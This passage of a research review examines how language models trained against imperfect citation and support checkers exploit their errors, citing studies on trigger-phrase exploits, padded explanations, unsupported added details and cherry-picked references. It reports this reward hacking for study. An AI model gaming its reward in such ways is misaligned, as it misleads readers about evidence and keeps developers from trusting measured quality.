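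where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), more optimization risks damage and offers little in return. Extra labels raise the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain grew with M at about the predicted rate.

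This theory fits a citation checker only loosely. It assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it, whereas a checker that reads the source should generalize to claims it has never seen. The studies also share the weakness of using a model in place of human raters. The curves by Gao and colleagues show a small model's judgment diverging from a larger one's. Their closest evidence on cited answers is a footnote reporting visually similar curves for WebGPT, which answers questions using a web browser. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. They only picked or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already written.

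### Errors that a policy can trigger

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because a program can compute every right answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, and altered the checking program so that it also accepted some wrong answers. This let them track the true reward and the false-pass rate at every step. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were right after training.

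| What the checker wrongly accepts | Qwen3, 1.7B parameters | OLMo3, 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Wrong answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Wrong answers containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random errors did little harm, as the noise argument predicts, even though the checker passed half of all wrong answers. The "python" error left both models far worse than before training, because they learned to write something like a Python program followed by an invented output. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning. That was enough to earn the full reward, so better reasoning would have earned nothing more.

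Wrong answers close to the right one resemble near misses in citation. The false-pass rate rose to almost 100 percent within about 50 steps, after which nearly every answer earned the same reward and learning stopped. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This lowered its initial error rate, but training results were worse, especially for OLMo3, apparently because the reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. A developer who compared the two checkers on a benchmark would have picked the one that trained the model less well.

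To find out what determines the damage, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word trigger phrases, using one training run for each. They found that the damage depends on how often the phrase appears before training and on its conditional advantage. Conditional advantage is the average advantage of answers containing the phrase when the exact checker, not the flawed one, assigns the rewards. It measures whether those answers tend to be better or worse than the rest of their group. Four of the runs illustrate the combinations of these two factors.

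| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Common phrases that accompany bad answers caused collapse. Phrases that accompany good answers spread even when they were rare, because training on the correct part of the reward made them more frequent, and accuracy then stalled. Rare phrases that accompany bad answers faded, although the checker rewarded them every time and simple selection, as in the citation example above, would have made them spread. The arithmetic of selection can therefore show that a checker is at risk, but it can't predict the outcome of a particular run.

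Gupta and Joshi summarize this rule as initial frequency multiplied by conditional advantage, though the original results show only a pattern across runs, not a formula. The outcome also depends on how reliably a trigger earns the reward. When "python" earned the reward in 80 percent of wrong answers, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. When it did so in half of them, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with an exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on the exact answers, so changing how often the trigger is rewarded can't affect it. A likelier reason is that right answers always earned the reward, so once the model could solve more than half of the problems, trying to solve them earned more than using the trigger.

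Systematic false fails did much less harm. One version of the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. A citation checker that wrongly rejects some sound citations might similarly change a policy's style without ruining its accuracy.

### Better writers make errors that are harder to catch

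A checker's false-pass rate can rise even when nobody trains against it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-pass rates were 32 and 83 percent. Even if it accepted every right solution, its J on the stronger model's work would be 0.17.

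The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model's errors didn't come from a harder set of problems. Nearly all judges showed the same trend, in mathematics and two other subjects. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the type of error. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface mistakes, while strong models make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Judges remained good at recognizing correct solutions, so the change would barely show on benchmarks made up mostly of good answers.

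This is distribution shift rather than selection, because Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, none of which had trained against the judge. Their result shows only what a checker might face as a policy improves. The result also carries over imperfectly to citations, because a citation checker can read the source, while these judges had to work out each answer themselves. Gao and colleagues saw no similar effect when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whose quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gupta and Joshi conclude that fixed tests may understate the false passes a policy can exploit, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

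### The reply: a policy near its start may never find the error

Defenders of fixed checkers can still doubt that this happens in practice, because a policy must produce a trigger before training can reinforce it. If the trigger appears once in a billion answers, a run of a million answers, like DR Tulu's, has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it, unless training makes it more likely. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote the trigger "python" during training, and its results matched those with an exact checker.

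When trained with the near-miss checker, the same model did worse than the base models. Its accuracy declined during training unless the checker accepted only answers within 0.01 percent of the right one, probably because the model could already produce nearly correct answers. Developers usually train citation policies from models that already write competently, so a policy may never produce a strange trigger word but will make many claims that go slightly beyond their source.

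Developers can also deliberately keep a policy close to its starting point. Aouad and colleagues describe limiting KL divergence with a "divergence budget" as the consensus method against over-optimization. The limit applies to the whole answer. Raising the share of the misleading kind of citation from 2 to 60 percent uses about 1.7 nats per citation, if the policy chooses each one independently. With a budget of 10 nats and 36 citations per answer, the policy could therefore raise the share only to about 19 percent, which leaves the checker's accuracy at 79 percent. With one citation per answer, it could reach 60 percent using less than a fifth of the budget.

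A budget also restrains good changes as much as bad ones. When Gao and colleagues added a KL divergence penalty to the reward, it acted like early stopping, and the policy's true quality at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the benefit of a budget comes from stopping near the point where true quality peaks, which a developer can find only by measuring true quality during the run.

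## Whether human ratings rise with the checker's score

A developer who wants to stop training near the peak of true quality needs people to judge the trained policy's outputs. Few research groups have collected such judgments on policies trained to support their claims. Three that did, between 2021 and 2023, all found that raters preferred the trained policy's outputs to those of the model it started from. Only one published enough numbers to compare its checker with its raters before and after training. In that study, the checker became much worse at catching the unsupported outputs that remained.

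### Summaries trained on an entailment score

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarize a news article in one sentence and rewarded it when an entailment classifier classified the summary as following from the article. Although the study doesn't involve citations, the article corresponds to the cited source and the summary to the claim. The summarizer's task is easier in one respect than that of a model that cites sources, because it never has to find a source or choose among several.

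The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories that uses each story's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the text to summarize. Journalists often put facts in the opening sentence that they don't repeat, so a model trained to imitate these sentences also learns to add details its source doesn't contain. Roit and colleagues, whose starting model was trained this way, cite an earlier finding that only 20 percent of the opening sentences follow from the rest of the story.

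The classifier has 11 billion parameters and answers 1 if the article entails the summary and 0 if it doesn't. The reward combines the classifier's verdict with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(classifier answers 1) + α × log(P_start / P_policy)

Here P_start and P_policy are the probabilities that the starting model and the current policy give to that summary. The second term is negative when the policy makes the summary more likely than the starting model did. A gain of one unit in the first logarithm offsets four units of drift in the strongly regularized run (α = 0.2) and nine in the weakly regularized run (α = 0.1). The weakly regularized run also sampled its summaries at a higher temperature (1 instead of 0.3), which makes word choice less predictable, so α alone doesn't account for the differences between the two runs.

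Roit and colleagues then had people rate 100 test summaries from each model, with three raters per summary. The raters decided whether they could put "According to the news article" in front of the summary, a test similar to the standard of Rashkin and colleagues. They had to answer "no" if the summary deviated even slightly from the article. The table compares their verdicts with the classifier's. "Filtered" is a model trained without reinforcement learning, using only the 60 percent of the XSum examples that the classifier passed. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and aren't in the paper.

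| Model | Checker passes | Raters accept | False-pass rate, at least | Kappa, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Filtered | 74.5% | 31.3% | 63% | 0.27 |
| Strongly regularized | 83.2% | 39.0% | 72% | 0.23 |
| Weakly regularized | 94.7% | 56.6% | 88% | 0.14 |

The results in the first two columns support training against a fixed checker. Between the starting model and the weakly regularized one, the checker's pass rate rose by 31 points and the human rate by 29. Going from strong to weak regularization added 11 points to the pass rate and 18 to the human rate, so human ratings were still rising when the experiment ended. There is no sign of the downturn that Gao and colleagues found, at least with this much optimization. More raters also said that the summary captured the article's main idea (78 percent, up from 62) and that it was concise (61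 percent, up from 35). An automatic measure not used in training, based on generating and answering questions about the text, rose from 41 to 55.

The 29-point gain in human ratings is larger than sampling error can explain. Roit and colleagues give 95 percent margins of 5 to 6 points, but these treat each model's 300 ratings as independent, although there are three for each of only 100 summaries. If the three raters always agreed, the margins would be 9 to 10 points, and the margin on the gain would be about 13.

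### What the checker missed

The same figures put a floor under the false-pass rate. Take 100 summaries from the weakly regularized model. The checker passes 94.7 of them and the raters accept 56.6. Even if the checker passed every summary that the raters accepted, it must also have passed at least 94.7 − 56.6 = 38.1 that they rejected. The raters rejected 43.4 in all, so the checker passed at least 38.1 / 43.4 = 88 percent of the unsupported summaries. In general, if p is the checker's pass rate and h is the human rate,

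false-pass rate ≥ (p − h) / (1 − h).

The minimum possible false-pass rate can rise even if the actual rate doesn't, so the last row should also be compared with the highest rate the starting model's figures allow. The checker passed 63.9 percent of the starting model's summaries and the raters rejected 72.7 percent, so the checker's false-pass rate on them was at most 63.9 / 72.7 = 88 percent. The rate could have been that high only if the checker rejected every summary the raters accepted. No usable classifier does that, so the false-pass rate almost certainly went up.

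Accuracy would hardly have shown the change. The checker agreed with the raters on at most 63 percent of the starting model's summaries and at most 62 percent of the weakly regularized model's. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, could have been as high as 0.35 for the starting model but no higher than 0.14 for the weakly regularized one.

Suppose the checker rejected no more than a tenth of the summaries that raters accepted. Then, of every 100 summaries from the starting model, 37 to 39 were unsupported but passed the checker, and 33 to 36 were unsupported and rejected. For the weakly regularized model, the ranges are 38 to 43 and 0 to 5. Training therefore removed nearly all of the errors that the checker could detect and left about as many undetectable ones as before. This matches the invented example of the plain mismatches and near misses.

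This pattern could arise without the policy learning to exploit the checker. It doesn't rule that out, though, because the totals don't show whether the same kinds of undetected error persisted or new ones replaced them. Either way, further training on the checker's reward could have helped little. Raters were still rejecting 43 percent of the summaries, but the checker was rejecting only about 5 percent, so removing all of the checker's remaining rejections could have raised the share that raters accepted by at most about 5 points. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot improve on errors the classifier doesn't detect.

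Roit and colleagues' inspection of the rejected summaries supports the arithmetic. By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the weakly regularized model's 100 summaries. In 28 of these, the model had added a small detail that the article didn't mention, usually a name, number, place or job title, and the classifier had passed most of the 28. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The researchers suspect that the classifier sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of on the article. A language-model judge could make the same mistake with a citation, by accepting a claim that its training data supports but the cited page doesn't.

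### How far to trust the bound

The raters applied a strict standard, accepting only 23.6 percent of the BBC's own opening sentences. Even before any reinforcement learning, the classifier accepted more than twice as many summaries as the raters did. Some of the false passes may therefore be summaries that a more lenient person would accept. All three raters gave the same verdict on support for only 60 percent of the summaries. A strict standard raises the false-pass rate in every row, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate increased with training, since the raters' instructions were the same for all the models.

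The two rates also come from different samples, the whole test set for the pass rate and 100 summaries for the human rate. In a random sample of 100, the checker's pass rate could differ from the published one by about 9 points for the starting model and 4 points for the weakly regularized one. If both differences shrank the gap, the floors would be 63 and 78 percent instead of 50 and 88. Errors in the human rates matter less. Moving those rates by the wider margins of 9 to 10 points puts the starting model's floor between 44 and 56 percent and the weakly regularized model's between 84 and 90.

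The raters may have rewarded shorter writing rather than better writing. The average summary shrank from about 22 words to 18 in the weakly regularized run. Roit and colleagues also followed individual summaries through the strongly regularized run and examined 60 whose classifier verdict had flipped, usually from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the offense for which police had arrested two people. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. In another 16, it had changed the main claim.

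A model can legitimately satisfy a support standard by leaving out unsupported details, but it can also leave out too much. When Roit and colleagues trained a model with 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the BBC's opening sentences. They call this reward hacking, and found no comparable change in length in models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

The result carries over to citations, though the settings differ. A summary is one sentence checked against one article, while a research answer may contain dozens of claims, each with its own sources. A model trained to cite sources can also search for a better source for a claim, which the summarizer could not do. The classifier dates from 2022, and current language-model judges may miss fewer added details. A better judge would start with a lower false-pass rate, but training would still remove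 the errors it catches faster than those it misses.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

Two earlier projects trained policies on reward models that had learned from human raters. The raters gave heavy weight to whether the sources backed the answer, though the reward models weren't pure support checkers.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI developed WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, collects quotations and writes an answer that refers to them. Human raters compared pairs of answers. Their instructions put unsupported information first among the criteria, followed by whether the answer addressed the question. A reward model learned to predict the raters' overall preference from about 16,000 of these comparisons.

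Raters preferred the policy trained with reinforcement learning to its starting model 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. They preferred the result of best-of-64 sampling from the starting model to a single answer 68 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning produced the smaller gain even though it moved the policy much further from the starting model. The run stopped at about 12 nats of KL divergence per answer, while picking the best of 64 amounts to about 3.2 nats by the formula that Gao and colleagues used. This comparison of distances is rough, because the 12 nats include the browsing steps, and a system that makes 64 attempts can also visit many more websites.

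One of the explanations Nakano and colleagues offer for the difference concerns the checker. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the starting policy and from best-of-n sampling, so it may have been easier to over-optimize with reinforcement learning than with selection. If so, its static agreement applied to answers chosen by selection but not to those from the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

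Nakano and colleagues also tested a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, as a substitute for human raters. Its scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n sampling up to 64 answers, and they used it for experiments that would have needed too many raters. However, they noted that it was a good predictor only when the policy had not been optimized with reinforcement learning. This is one of the few reports that an automatic judge stopped being a good substitute for people after a policy was trained on a similar judge, but they don't give a figure for how much worse its predictions became.

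Nakano and colleagues also used human ratings to help decide when to stop training their largest model. They had people rate the results under a few limits on KL divergence, then stopped according to the reward model's score within the chosen limit. The 58 percent therefore comes from a run tuned partly with human ratings, and a developer who trained until the reward stopped rising might not do as well.

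DeepMind's GopherCite had a narrower task, closer to citation checking. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained the 280-billion-parameter model to give an answer and one quotation. A program forces the quotation to match the source word for word, so the model can't invent evidence. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer was both supported and plausible.

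The table gives the share of questions for which raters judged the policy's answer both supported and plausible. Natural Questions contains short factual questions, and ELI5 contains requests for explanations posted on a Reddit forum.

| Policy and selection | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
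| Starting policy, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised human ratings by about 10 points on both question sets when the policy wrote a single answer. With 115 and 121 questions, each gain is about as large as its 90 percent margin of error, but two similar gains are unlikely to be luck. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers added much more, raising the starting policy from 50 to 80 percent on Natural Questions. That is close to the 83.5 percent that raters gave the dataset's own human-chosen answers and evidence.

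Combining reinforcement learning with selection by the reward model gave mixed results. With selection, the trained policy scored 5 points below the starting policy on Natural Questions and 9 points above it on ELI5, but neither difference is clear at this sample size. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the policy's answers less varied, so choosing among them helped less, and that the training questions leaned toward ELI5. They also found that on ELI5 the share of plausible answers from the trained policy fell as the reward model chose among more candidates. This decline is consistent with over-optimization but could have other causes.

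A different experiment suggests that the reward model could still distinguish good answers from bad ones after it had been used to train the policy and select its answers. Menick and colleagues tested a policy trained with reinforcement learning, with the reward model picking the best of 16 answers to each question. Raters judged 67 percent of the selected answers to ELI5 questions both supported and plausible. When the system instead replied "I don't know" whenever its answer scored below a threshold, and so answered only 70 percent of the questions, that share rose to more than 80 percent. These figures imply that raters would have accepted at most about 36 percent of the answers that the threshold removed.

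This supports reward models built from human ratings, but it is weaker evidence about frozen checkers. Menick and colleagues collected their ratings in several rounds, each time on answers from their latest models, so the reward model had learned from outputs similar to those it would score. Roit and colleagues used a classifier trained on general entailment data and never updated it.

### When raters are also mistaken

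All of these studies use human ratings as the true reward, but raters make errors, and training can favor answers that benefit from them. Nakano and colleagues found that their raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, so they didn't directly test whether WebGPT produced fewer of them. Their raters agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. The researchers also warn that their procedure gives the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even when these don't fairly reflect the evidence. Human approval could then rise with the reward while the answers became more one-sided.

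Raters can judge an answer supported even when it isn't true. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59 percent of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22 percent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters accepted the quotation as support, though their comments suggest they knew the claim wasn't literally true. These answers came from the model before reinforcement learning, with the reward model choosing each one from 16 candidates, so they don't show that training caused the problem. Still, a checker that agreed perfectly with these raters would have rewarded the answer about wings.

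The attribution standard excludes truth by design, so such an answer isn't necessarily a failure of citation checking. But a rise in human-rated support shows only that people find the sources convincing. None of the support ratings in these studies establishes whether the sources were a fair choice.

### Citation rewards without a human comparison

Later projects have trained models directly on a citation score, usually relying mainly on other automatic scores to show that the training worked. Those scores are weaker evidence the more closely the judge that assigns them resembles the judge used in training.

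Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four public benchmarks, whose rubrics people had written or checked. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on scientific literature questions from 72.3 to 88.3, on health questions from 38.1 to 52.8, and on two broader sets by about 7 and 6 points. The scientific benchmark, which showed the largest gain, also measures citation precision and recall. These benchmarks are more independent than the training reward because they were written for other purposes. But their scores combine many qualities besides citation and don't include a human verdict on each cited claim, so they would probably rise if the answers became more complete, even if individual claims were no better supported.

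The evidence is more circular in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from five retrieved passages. An entailment classifier rewarded each sentence that its cited passages supported and each citation that contributed to the support. A third reward was for correct answers. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidates for each sentence, keeps the one with the highest reward, and is then trained to imitate the resulting answers.

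The final test used the same 11-billion-parameter classifier that had supplied the citation rewards for rejection sampling. For reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues used a smaller classifier to save time. The table shows the percentage of sentences that the large classifier classified as supported on three question sets.

| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.8 | 18.7 | 49.7 |
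| Reinforcement learning, smaller classifier | 76.3 | 17.8 | 51.3 |
| Rejection sampling, same classifier as the test | 76.7 | 18.6 | 58.8 |
| Both | 77.8 | 19.5 | 60.9 |

On ELI5, where most of the improvement occurred, the score rose by 9 points when the reward came from the same classifier used in the test, and by less than 2 when it came from a different one. Part of the larger gain may be due to sentences that suit the test classifier. But the run with the larger gain also used rejection sampling, while the other used reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling may be the better method here, since it also did better on the correctness of ASQA answers, which a program checks by matching text. Because the method and the classifier changed together, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

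Huang and colleagues also tested the trained models on ExpertQA, whose questions had not appeared in training. On an entailment-based measure, the share of supported sentences rose from 51 to 66 percent. A measure of the factual correctness of individual claims barely changed, from 83.5 before training to 83.8 after. These results are compatible, since a model can cite better sources for claims that were already true, but the correctness scores don't independently confirm the large gain in support.

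Huang and colleagues used human judgment only after training, when they read 30 answers from the best model and sorted the citation errors they found. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors, of which 12 were misreadings of the cited passages, six were citations of irrelevant passages, and one was a mix-up of passage numbers. In one misreading, the model listed "Kiske" among singer Michael Kiske's music groups, although the cited passage describes an album of that name. Training against a classifier would be expected to leave such near misses behind, but without a similar reading of the starting model's answers, nobody can tell whether they had become more common. The breakdown also doesn't show how many of the 12 misreadings the classifier had passed.

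The human review of the CaRR judge by Zhang and colleagues has the opposite gap, since it covered only citations written before reinforcement learning. In both projects, the claim that training improved citation support therefore depends on the judge that helped train the model.

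## Which checker errors a trained policy exploits

A policy can raise its citation score without helping the reader by writing unsupported claims that the checker accepts, or by writing supported claims that nobody needed. The invented tram answer scored 0.72 under DR Tulu's citation reward, and rewording its unsupported reason to mislead the judge raised the score to 0.76. If the policy instead added five sentences restating the town's population in different ways, each citing snippet B, the mean F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.77 and the reward would rise to 0.86.

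Only the misleading wording exploits a checker error. It is a false pass, so it lowers the checker's agreement with human raters. The checker correctly passes the five population sentences, which a rater would also accept, so its measured accuracy stays the same or improves while the answer gets worse. These sentences are a problem because the reward covers whether a claim is supported but not whether it is useful. A more accurate checker would reject the misleading wording but still accept the population sentences. As with verbatim copying, only the rubric part of DR Tulu's reward can discourage them.

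Recent experiments have recorded what policies learn from flawed rewards, and incomplete rewards account for most of the clearest cases.

### Padding with extra reasons

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every output. A list of access rules allows or blocks requests, such as an intern's attempt to email credentials to a public website. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the type of data and the number of earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can try them all. A 4-billion-parameter language model reads the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

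An explanation's cited reasons are the features it mentions. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values forces the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. Precision is the share of cited reasons that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites. The true score, which the researchers call faithfulness, is the F1 of precision and recall, using the same formula as DR Tulu's reward, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

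They then trained the model against several imperfect checkers while the program recorded the true score. One checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient, so citing extra features did not lower the score. After 150 training steps, the policy averaged 0.940 on this checker for access rules it had not seen in training. Its true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, and in a second run it fell to 0.639. Two runs rewarded with the exact score ended at 0.838 and 0.905.

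The policy had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training cites eight features, only three of them relevant to the decision. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true score is 0.55, but the checker gave it 1.00. The explanations became slightly shorter during training, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the padding. The starting model already cited five or six features, so padding was easy to reach from its existing behavior. How easily a policy could reach an exploit also mattered in the trigger-phrase experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

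A checker that scored only recall had the same effect. It reported 0.974 at the end of training, when true faithfulness was 0.692.

### Selection error

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each checker on artificial explanations of 60 requests. Some gave a complete minimal reason, and others gave half of one, cited every feature, cited only irrelevant features, stated the wrong decision or gave no reasons at all. They measured selection error, which is the share of pairs with different true scores in which the checker prefers the worse explanation, with a tie counting as half. A checker that ranks pairs no better than chance has a selection error of 0.5.

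Selection error is a suitable measure for reinforcement learning with GRPO because GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group. A checker that scores every answer 0.3 too low has a large average error but a selection error of 0. It would train the policy as well as an exact checker. The researchers also recorded the average score error, which is positive if the checker overrates explanations and negative if it underrates them.

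The table gives both measures on the kinds of rules used in training. Where it lists two results, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | Average score error | True faithfulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
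| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| One access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The last three checkers did little or no harm. The one with a missing rule underrated the trained policy's explanations by more than 0.3 on average, yet that policy did about as well as those trained on the exact score. In one of its two runs, merging similar features did slightly more harm than the researchers had predicted.

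The judge's result is encouraging for citation checking, but its job was easier than a citation judge's. The judge, a Claude Haiku model, only identified which features an explanation cited, and the exact program then scored that list, so the judge never had to decide whether a reason was good. The result comes from one run. At the start of training, the judge overrated the policy's explanations, giving them 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, although it had underrated the artificial explanations in the audit. The audit's selection error predicted the harmless outcome, but its average score error had the wrong sign for the policy's first outputs.

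Random errors on 15 percent of features left faithfulness below its starting level of 0.731 and did about as much harm as the sufficiency checker, so the table doesn't support the idea that random errors only slow training. This is heavy noise, because with ten features about 80 percent of explanations contain at least one error. A developer would see different symptoms in the two cases, since the noisy checker underrates the policy while the sufficiency checker shows nearly perfect results.

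Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the losses with a formula:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps with a usable signal

Here the loss is measured against the exact-reward runs, and a step has a usable signal if the scores within the group differ. The constant β is 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for checkers that underrate them. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7 percent of steps had a usable signal, so the formula gives a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207. The actual loss was 0.204. However, the researchers fitted the constants to these same runs after training.

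### What the replication confirmed

The researchers repeated the experiment with different training software, on the same model and on Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker again overrated the policy's explanations, and the policy cited more features than the exact-reward policy in every run. It was also less faithful than the exact-reward policy in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

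The size of the loss did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For the first of these comparisons, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers tested the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the model's weights as explanations, but neither explained the gap. They could not test a larger model because it didn't fit on their hardware.

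The starting model's ability affected the loss. Longer supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the loss for Phi-3.5-mini from 0.017 to 0.087. Doubling the amount of reinforcement learning from the weaker starting point caused no measurable loss. A developer who tests a checker on a weak model could therefore miss a problem that a more capable policy would exploit.

The replication also measured losses only against the exact-reward runs, so a loss means that the policy learned less than it could have, not necessarily that it got worse than its starting model. The original runs are better evidence of an actual decline.

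The researchers also tested their models on real access rules from public software projects. The padded model still cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Many of these rules have few features, so citing almost everything lowers precision only slightly. A single combined score can therefore hide padding even when it includes precision.

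### How far cited reasons resemble cited sources

A sufficiency checker tests whether the cited reasons together settle the decision. DR Tulu's judge similarly rates all the snippets cited for a claim as one block, so adding a pointless snippet to a well-supported claim would lower neither the support rating nor the relevance rating. DeepRubric's format score also rewards additional distinct citations, up to six. A policy could therefore learn to attach several sources to every claim, as the access-rule model learned to list extra features. Huang and colleagues guard against this by rewarding each citation only if it contributes to the support.

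A human rater applying the attribution standard would still accept a claim with one good source and five pointless ones, so the padding would not count as a false pass. Similarly, the sufficiency checker was correct that the padded explanations contained enough reasons. Readers would have more sources to open, but the checker's agreement with raters on support would not fall.

The comparison is limited, partly because the access-rule model chooses from ten features listed in its prompt, while a research model has to find its sources. Whether a feature settles a decision can be calculated, but judging whether a passage supports a claim requires reading both. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of a claim that adds one small unsupported detail, the error that the classifier of Roit and colleagues most often missed. The researchers used a language model, not human raters, to check the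 exact program's reading of the explanations.

### Checkers that give every answer the same score

A checker can also fail without the policy exploiting it. In the access-rule experiment, the checker that tested only for the correct decision gave nearly every explanation full marks. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight explanations in the group had the same score, so the policy learned nothing from those steps.

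Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, describe the opposite case, in which the checker gives almost no credit to anything. They call this signal collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical questions after searching a library of abstracts and textbooks. The reward was

reward = base × (1 + φ) + format penalty,

where the base depends mostly on how well the answer matches a reference answer. The checker determines φ by judging each claim in the answer against the retrieved evidence. A supported claim counts +1, a neutral claim 0 and a contradicted claim −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence, and φ is the average.

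The researchers compared four checkers in this role. In the table, support is the share of claims judged, after training, to follow from the evidence. BERTScore automatically measures similarity to a physician-written answer, and the untrained model scored 0.538 on it.

| Checker used as the reward | Support | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities from a medical language model | 0% by its own verdicts, 80.1% by GPT-4o-mini's | 0.599 |
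| Small classifier trained on clinical notes | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits the claims, the medical model scores them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini does both | 86.1% | 0.591 |

The first checker used Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, and chose whichever of the three labels the model gave the highest probability. It labeled more than 97 percent of claims neutral, so φ was close to 0 for nearly every answer. Ji and colleagues report that the same model is accurate on balanced tests, but their figure of 81.2 percent is for a version with additional training on this kind of task, so it doesn't show that the first checker would have passed such a test.

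This checker rejected almost all of the claims, but GPT-4o-mini accepted 80 percent of them. If GPT-4o-mini was roughly right, the checker had a false-fail rate near 100 percent and a false-pass rate near zero, so its Youden's index was about zero and it gave no useful signal for training. The policy improved anyway because the other parts of the reward and the required answer format still worked.

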